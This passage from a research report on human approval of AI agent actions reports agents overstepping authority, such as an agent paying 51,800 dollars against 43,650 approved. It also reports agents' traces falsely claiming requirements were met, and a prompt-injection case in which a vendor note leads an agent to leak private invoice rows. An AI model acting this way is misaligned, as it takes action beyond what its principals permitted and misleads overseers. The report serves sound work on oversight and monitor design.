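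$$\mathcal{L}_t(z')\supseteq\bigcup_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}_t(z_i)$$

Here 𝓛ₜ is the ancestry recorded after *t* events. The agent wrote the payment file from the invoice and the supplier record. The letter of 4 March is an ancestor of the supplier record, and therefore of the payment file. The clerk can then see that the payment file and the supplier record match because both draw on the letter, so the match does not independently confirm what the letter says.

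Lineage matters most when each step looks permissible. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's lineage connects it to the rows the user wanted to keep private.

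The rule establishes only that the new file might contain something from a given input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges that such tracking "may be overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label. If an agent searches the whole mailbox before it writes a payment file, the file's ancestry will include thousands of emails, and the clerk will learn nothing from the list. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that tracking by path alone also flags harmless work, and that the trail can break when an agent stores data in one session and retrieves it in another. The six days between the letter and the payment would break the trail unless the supplier record's ancestry was stored with it.

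### Allowed, violation or unknown

Before a consequential action, the Ledger's monitor compares the combined effect of the agent's steps with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

$$V(P,S_t,a)=\begin{cases}\text{unknown} & \text{if } G_t \text{ lacks records needed to judge } a\\ \text{violation} & \text{if the records suffice and } \Phi(S_t,a) \text{ breaks } P\\ \text{allowed} & \text{if the records suffice and } \Phi(S_t,a) \text{ respects } P\end{cases}$$

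*P* is the policy, *a* is the proposed action and *S*ₜ is everything the monitor has recorded so far, including the lineage graph *G*ₜ. The function Φ computes the effects *a* would have in state *S*ₜ.

If the monitor can read the call log and finds no call-back, the payment breaks section 6 and the verdict is "violation". If the log shows a proper call-back and nothing else is wrong, the verdict is "allowed". If the phone system is down, the verdict is "unknown". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the payment as "allowed" or "violation" even when the phone system is down.

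The formula tests for completeness first, so a gap in the records produces "unknown" even when the other records already prove a violation. This makes no difference to software that blocks the payment on either result, but it would hide a violation the approver needs to know about. The packet should therefore show both the violation and the gap.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violating actions and 120 matching proper ones in email, cloud documents and procurement. It detected 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on the proper actions. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor, or made its work harder, and counted how many of the 80 violations that had built up over several steps it still caught:

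| Monitor | Multi-step violations detected | False alerts on proper actions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 (86.2%) | 5 of 120 |
| Without lineage | 48 of 80 (60.0%) | 6 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 15 of 120 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 (20.0%) | 3 of 120 |
| With incomplete event records | 51 of 80 (63.8%) | 8 of 120 |
| Against attacks adapted to it | 60 of 80 (75.0%) | 5 of 120 |

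Without the policy, the monitor flagged more proper requests and missed more forbidden ones, because it relied on generic warnings about sensitive actions. This supports quoting the user's own restriction in the packet. The percentages are less reliable than they look, since the 120 violations are scripted variants of only 24 situations.

The monitor can also block actions by itself. In simulated attacks on two small language models, blocking every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown" cut the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when event records were incomplete, blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

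Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear violations and sending unknowns to a person, with the missing evidence specified. The software would then hold invoice 4471 without asking anyone to approve it, and the clerk would arrange the call-back. That is a better use of her time than judging a transfer the policy already forbids.

### Binding the approval to the payment

Once the clerk approves a transfer, the software must make sure the bank receives exactly that transfer and no other. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which agents needed approval before a financial action. Agents broke this requirement in 41 of the 255 attempts that went ahead. They acted without prior approval in 31, exceeded the approved amount in five and paid too little in five. One agent, running on Gemini 4 Argon, transferred 51,800 dollars when it had authority for only 43,650, even though it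 had read that its revised request was still pending. The agents running on Grok 4.7 did not break the requirement in any of their 67 attempts.

Binding an approval to an action usually relies on a digest, a short code that a standard function computes from a text. Changing one digit of the account number changes the code. In UT Austin's scheme, the approval holds the digest of the exact action, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a single-use number that prevents a second payment on the same approval. Just before acting, the software recomputes the digest and stops if it differs.

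The digest covers the action, but the facts behind the approval can still change. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review. It approves one at 4,800, and a revised estimate of 7,200 arrives before the money goes out. The old approval was valid and the payment matches it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer. Their software lists every fact behind an approval and cancels the permission to act if any of them changes. Changing the fact back does not restore the permission. For invoice 4471, the software would recheck the supplier record, the invoice status and the call log just before 18:00. The last check and the transfer have to form one uninterrupted step, or a fact could change between them.

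In a scripted replay of 42 cases, this design identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and arranged a correction for the one already carried out. A simpler system that never rechecked approvals missed all 15. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and chose the comparison, so the replay shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often real approvals become invalid.

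An expiry time limits how long such changes can accumulate. Fifteen minutes suits a payment that is sent immediately, but a clerk who approves at 14:15 for an 18:00 payment run needs a longer window, which makes the final check more important. For purchases an agent makes without the user present, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

Bernstein computes its digest from the whole card, including the agent's stated reasons and any warning that the action is irreversible. After a loss, the company can therefore prove what the approver saw as well as what she approved. For invoice 4471, it could prove whether her screen showed that the call-back was missing.

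A matching digest does not make a payment right, since the digest would also match if the approved account number were a fraudster's. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) also shows that an approved command can have effects missing from its recorded fields, even without an attacker.

### What fits on the first screen

A clerk with 40 payments to clear in an hour has 90 seconds for each, and reading the whole packet would take most of that time. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, with the risk visible, instead of showing long logs or raw data. The first screen for invoice 4471 could hold the exact transfer, the consequence statement, section 6 of the policy, the missing call-back, the deadline and the buttons. The purchase order, the letter, the contract, the call-log search and the full trace would open from links beside the claims they support.

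Facts that could change the answer belong on the first screen. In the worked example of the previous section, a missing call-back raised the chance of fraud from 2% to 27%, so the packet must not put it behind a link that a busy clerk may never open. The match between invoice and purchase order can go behind a link, because a fraudster who redirects a genuine invoice doesn't affect the match. The agent's rationale starts with that match, so a screen built around the rationale would give the most space to the least useful evidence.

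A single sentence may not be enough when data has passed through several files. For these cases, Hossain and colleagues propose a compact diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The approver would still see the consequence statement first and could open the diagram or derivation from there.

### Smaller packets for smaller actions

A full packet for every action would wear approvers out. Suppose the company buys printer paper for 60 euros from a supplier whose account has not changed. Even at a 2% fraud rate, the average loss would be 1.20 euros, while a five-minute review by a clerk paid 30 euros an hour costs 2.50 euros. One line with the amount and payee is enough for such a payment, or the company could skip the approval request and check a sample of these payments each month.

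*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do on a company's behalf, makes a similar distinction. In its example, an agent can use its standing authority to handle a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs verified evidence of the payee and the destination account, and two people must approve the same digest.

The amount of evidence an approver sees should depend on whether the payment can be reversed, as well as on its size. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. An AI agent handles 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent writes up a diagnosis and a proposed fix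 for an engineer to approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A payment can move between such levels. Preparing a transfer needs little evidence, but releasing it needs the full packet.

AP2 also lets a user approve limits in advance, and the agent can then make any purchase within them. UT Austin's slides say an approval should cover one exact effect, never a goal. The two positions are compatible for small payments if code can check every limit, as with "up to 200 euros each, to suppliers whose accounts have not changed, until Friday". Code could not check "pay whatever seems reasonable". The limits also need a cap on the total, because an agent could split 48,200 euros into 241 payments of 200 euros without exceeding the limit on each payment.

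## Experiments that change what the approver sees

The packet for invoice 4471 is based on the assumption that people decide better when the screen shows facts that differ between right and wrong actions. Hossain and colleagues tested this assumption by presenting an agent's requests on four different screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each participant decided on 12 requests, six proper and six in breach of the user's instructions. Sessions took about 20 minutes and produced 960 decisions in total.

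The requests came from email and calendar work, cloud documents, and procurement, and some followed a long series of earlier steps. In about a third of the bad requests, the breach, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, was visible in the call itself. In the rest, like the email with raw invoice rows in report.csv, the reader could see the breach only by connecting the call with earlier steps.

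The bare prompt gave a short description of the next action. Another screen added the exact arguments of the tool call. The chronological log added the user's original instructions and every recorded event. The Ledger's screen contained the same facts as the log, but it highlighted the events that mattered and stated their combined effect directly above the buttons. It never labelled an action a violation, because that would have given its users information that the log's users lacked.

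| Screen | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

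Unsafe approvals were 31 points lower with the Ledger than with the bare prompt, and nearly three quarters of that drop came from adding facts. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people per screen.

People also refused more proper requests as the screens showed more information, so some of the improvement could be mere suspicion. The sensitivity measure *d′* can separate suspicion from the ability to tell good requests from bad ones. Calculated from the pooled counts, it is 1.26 for the bare prompt, 1.45 with exact arguments, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the Ledger. Ledger users refused 14% of proper requests. If they had only been more suspicious than users of the bare prompt, they would have approved about 43% of bad requests at that refusal rate. They approved 24%, so they were also better at telling good requests from bad ones.

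The bare prompts in this study must have given users some useful information, because users who saw them refused 45% of the bad requests and only 8% of the proper ones. People would probably do worse with a prompt like "Pay invoice 4471?", which reads the same whoever owns the bank account.

The log added both the user's restriction and the history of events at once, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. People still approved a third of the bad requests when using the log and a quarter when using the Ledger, even though every relevant fact was on the screen.

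### The same facts in a different arrangement

The step from the log to the Ledger is the most interesting one for designers because it needs no extra data, but its effect is also the least certain result in the study. Ledger users made ten fewer unsafe approvals than log users, a raw difference of 8.3 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences in how careful participants were and how hard the scenarios were. The estimated reduction was 7.9 points. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals and 3.8 points more (the 95% credible interval). This range includes zero, so rearranging the facts may have had no effect.

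If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the interval implies about a 90% chance that the rearrangement helps at least a little. A designer might reasonably adopt the rearrangement on those odds, but the study does not establish that it helps.

The intervals for comprehension and legitimate approvals also include zero. The clearest difference is that people decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, and that interval, from 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero. They found the two screens about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the bare prompt. The Ledger seems to reduce the work of connecting events, but people still have to read them.

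The results by type of request suggest when one sentence is enough. In workflows of 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 bad requests with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. When the breach depended on a chain of linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. These groups are small and overlap, but Hossain and colleagues propose adding a diagram for such chains because the Ledger did no better than the log on them.

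All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. In real use, they would come from the monitor behind the Ledger. That monitor sometimes misses a violation, and when it does, the screen would show no warning.

### The rates applied to ordinary work

Half the requests in the experiment were bad, while in the payment example only 2% were fraudulent. Suppose an approver handles 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, and makes errors at the rates in the study. With the bare prompt, she approves about 11 bad requests and refuses 82 good ones. With the Ledger, she approves about 5 bad requests and refuses 139 good ones. In both cases, only about one refusal in ten stops a bad action.

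With the Ledger, the approver therefore stops six more bad actions and holds up 57 more good ones, or about nine for each extra bad action stopped. On these figures, the Ledger is worth using if a bad action costs more than about nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. In the payment example, a bad action costs 32 times as much, and the Ledger reduces the expected loss per 1,000 requests from about 653,000 euros to 441,000. The approver also spends nearly five more hours reading.

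This projection is uncertain because it assumes that people behave the same way when bad requests are rare. A participant who sees a bad request half the time has good reason to look for the next one, but a clerk who sees one in fifty will come to expect that requests are fine and will probably approve more of them, good and bad. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are this rare.

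The projected number of good requests refused also seems too high, because the 97% approval rate in Claude Code is inconsistent with refusing 14% of good requests. The experiment probably made people warier than they are at work, so the projection likely overstates wrongful refusals and understates the bad actions that get through.

Even the ranking of the screens might change after a few hundred routine requests, because the Ledger takes twice as long to read as the bare prompt and an approver may stop reading it properly. Twelve decisions are too few to show whether this happens.

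### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely how people read a trace, the record of an agent's steps. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

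In the opening study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using the unmodified trace. One task asked how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

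A simpler task, adding a pizza to an online basket, went wrong in one of nine attempts. The log listed three added items and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. The present-state field in an evidence packet is meant to catch this kind of error by reading the basket's contents from the shop's system instead of the agent's log.

Participants also wanted more options when the agent stopped to ask permission. Several wanted to propose an alternative, but the screen offered only "accept" and "reject".

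The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary briefly described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the opening study, used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct, with the full trace still available.

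When the answer was wrong, participants judged it accurately in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the cited summary. Participants did different tasks with each kind of summary, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

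Participants' comments help explain why the flowchart did so badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by the agent's process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the last page, so a sensible plan is only weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

Other participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence. One accepted a wrong answer after finding support for every criterion they could think of, but this check could not cover criteria they had not thought of. The specification helped here because it showed the reader assumptions and unmet requirements. One participant ranked it highest because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

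### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final study, the researchers built one screen that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this screen for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They took a little under four minutes per answer on average.

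The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply the counts in this table:

| Result | Ordinary trace | Trace with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
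| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The small gain in accuracy with the new screen came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new screen, although the interval for that effect includes zero.

With the ordinary trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, but with the new screen they were slightly more confident in the wrong ones. The interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors only just excludes zero, and it rests on 11 misses per screen. Still, confidence ratings like these would be little help to a company that asked approvers to flag decisions they felt unsure about.

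The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met it. The Ledger's statements instead described what had actually happened, and in that study people's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the Ledger than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but they give a reason to keep an agent's claims visibly separate from recorded facts.

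Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which an approver with a queue can seldom do. This may have hidden a difference between the screens, since a person who repeats the work does not need a good summary of it.

### Checks that could not expose the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* traces step by step how people check an agent's code, to find where the checking fails. Its 36 participants, all with at least basic Python skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement the tests did not cover. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

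People readily noticed the defects that made the tests fail, but they resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The supplied tests passed on both correct code and code with a silent defect, so a pass ruled out obvious failures but could not help distinguish between the two. Many participants still relied on it. One recalled running the example cases and the supplied tests, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

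Most participants did more than run the tests. The researchers classified their messages, test runs and edits, and counted how many of the 71 cases reached each stage:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
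| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss, 23 cases, came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.

In one task, a function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version also ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge is a sensible check of the requirements, but the defective version passes. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and the code returns 50. The clerk's comparison of invoice 4471 with the purchase order is like the cancelled-charge test, because it is a sensible check that can pass even when something is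 wrong.

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, so better reading would not have helped. In five others, the participant produced the right evidence but misunderstood it. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

An approval screen that reports "all tests passed" can lead approvers to make the same mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that systems explain what the passing tests establish and point out requirements that no test covers. The researchers did not build such a screen, so its effect is unknown, but it would address the stage at which most of their participants went wrong.

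### Skill, feedback and recent failures

People who resolved silent defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on them, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed them. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Employers should therefore choose approvers who know the work, and not assume that someone who uses agents every day will check them well.

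The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases but the timetable defect in only 1 of 12. The timetable code wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Participants' average confidence in that task was still 4.08 out of 5.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but in the second they were more likely to recognise a defect when they had evidence of one. Practice may account for some of this improvement, but the result is still a reason to tell approvers about errors they let through. The approval screen can't include that feedback because the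 outcome isn't known until after the decision.

*Looks Fine to Me* also hints that a single uneventful approval may be enough to make people less careful. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the order of tasks made no difference overall, so the effect needs a larger test.

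No one tried to deceive the participants in this experiment. According to Hossain and colleagues, *"Are You Sure?"* (2026), a study of 303 people by Li and colleagues, found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

### Pilots and management by consent

Aviation researchers studied the same arrangement long before language-model agents existed. Under "management by consent", an automated system proposes a goal or an action and needs the operator's agreement to go ahead. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and stopped.

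In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect or want, and may do less or more than the pilot expected.

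The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why an extra action is easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. If a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach. The new runway appears on the display as expected, so the pilot has no reason to look for the deletion.

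An approver who checks an agent's proposed action against her own request can make the same mistake. If she asked for a new delivery address on an order, she will look for the address and may not notice that the agent's edit also removes the delivery date. The packet's side-by-side view of the old and new text would show her the deletion.

Olson reports a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to catch an error still missed it. He blames a cluttered display full of similar-looking numbers. Anyone relying on a record of clicks would have concluded that those pilots had checked. An approver can likewise open the call log linked in an evidence packet and overlook a missing entry.

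Pilots were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them when the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. When the aircraft climbed instead, they were slow to respond because they had a poor sense of its current altitude, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they assumed was faulty.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control and also among those with low trust in the automation. Telling approvers to be suspicious of an agent may therefore help little if they do not know what to look for.

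Adding a second approver may also help less than companies hope. According to Olson, research on crews found that the second crew member catches relatively few errors because both people understand the situation similarly. Two approvers who read the same incomplete screen have the same problem. Giving one of them another source, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract, would make the second approval more independent.

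These findings deserve weight because the participants were professionals doing a familiar job. The pilots also met a conflict in every descent, so rarity alone doesn't explain the misses. But 1990s cockpit displays differ greatly from an approval screen in an office, and a pilot has to keep flying while deciding.

### Small samples and frequent errors

A study with 20 people per screen can detect a 31-point drop in unsafe approvals but can't confirm an 8-point one. If rearranging the facts does reduce unsafe approvals by 8 points, a study would need about 90 people per screen for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. With groups of 20, a few unusually careful people could account for the ten fewer unsafe approvals with the Ledger. Hossain and colleagues do not say how they assigned volunteers to screens, and they describe their analysis as exploratory because they did not register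 it in advance. The last Microsoft study had only 12 participants, but each used both screens, which removes much of the effect of differences between people.

Researchers make so many requests bad for a practical reason. At a 2% rate, the 240 decisions on one screen would include about five bad requests, too few to estimate what share of them people miss. Collecting 120 bad requests, as Hossain and colleagues did for each screen, would take 6,000 decisions, or about 55 hours of work on the Ledger's screen. Studies with a realistic rate therefore need far more people, such as the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands.

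Laboratory conditions can make people more or less careful. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* put in less effort because the "tasks felt low stakes". Another, after learning of a failure, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. An accounts clerk has more to lose from a fraud than either programmer, but she also has a queue to clear and usually no reason to suspect a trap. She may also know the supplier well enough to notice something odd that a volunteer could not.

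Hossain and colleagues say the necessary next experiment is to give people consequence statements that are wrong or incomplete and measure how many they catch. Microsoft's test of its checklist comes closest so far, because the checklist repeated the agent's mistaken claims that it had met requirements. Checklist users accepted nearly half of the wrong answers and were more confident in them than people who had only the ordinary trace.

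## Experiments on explanations, sources and forced thinking

Including the agent's reasons in an approval request seems safer than omitting them, because a bad reason might alert the approver to a bad action. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on AI advice. In a typical experiment, an AI system suggests an answer to a question, some participants also see an explanation, and everyone then gives a final answer. Accepting a wrong suggestion is called overreliance, and its rate corresponds to the unsafe approval rate.

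### Reasons that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

By 2020, several studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made participants follow such an AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood its explanations.

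Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version.

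The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so these effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject wrong advice. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task unaided, and they may have learned to distrust the AI.

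Explanations written by an expert did not raise accuracy significantly either, but people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. A company that asked its approvers whether they found an agent's reasons helpful could easily conclude that the reasons were improving decisions even if they were not.

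### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people on mazes with four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

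The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares wide, because following a line takes far less effort than searching a big maze. Writing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version ever accepted a wrong exit.

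People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. A company can therefore encourage checking by making it easier or by rewarding it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, extended the argument to 29 tasks from earlier studies, which they sorted by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In 24 tasks it did not, and in none of these did explanations clearly help a person and an AI working together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the five where it did, which included mazes and trivia questions, the pair outperformed both. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, so this split is weaker evidence than the maze experiments.

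The explanation "The account number matches the supplier's record" is like the path written in words, because the clerk has to open the record and compare the numbers herself to check it. Showing the new account number beside the one the company used for its last 11 payments is closer to the blue line.

Fok and Weld also point out that a bad path does not prove the maze has no valid one. Similarly, a missing call-back does not prove a payment is fraudulent, but it is enough reason for the clerk to hold it.

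### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither an explanation from the AI nor a confidence figure made a significant difference.

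The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the three tasks in one study, which all used the same interface, show the contrast. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, choosing approvers who know the work helps a company more than adding explanations to the screen.

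Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies, and by October 2026 had covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI explained itself. That is only weak evidence that explanations help people judge, since following a more accurate AI more often would produce the same gain.

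Both analyses are also less useful for approvals because they measure average performance. An explanation that made people accept more good advice and more bad advice could raise the rate of unsafe approvals without changing the average.

### Sources instead of reasons

An explanation is a rationale, while a source is part of the basis. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to three web pages, or both.

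| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The top row looks backwards because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an approval screen needs to do. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

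Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, participants said in 65% of cases that they would probably ask one. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. In the payment example, the follow-up question is the call-back to the supplier, so a fluent rationale could discourage the approver from taking the one step that would expose the fraud.

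Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources in the four questions that had links, and 45 opened at least one in each of the four. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. This difference may be because careful people were more likely to click. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate.

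People noticed some errors without clicking. In three of the 12 wrong answers, the explanation contradicted itself. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. With only three such questions, other differences between the two groups could explain the gap, but the result supports putting contrary evidence in plain view.

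More people look at the evidence in some settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and three people opened none. This may be partly because a passage takes less effort to read than a web page. Explanations did not increase overreliance in that study.

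The form of the evidence also matters. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked its claims about data to the steps of its analysis, shown in a small window. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had the program code or no explanation. The steps were probably easier to follow than the code.

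### Faster checking and more missed errors

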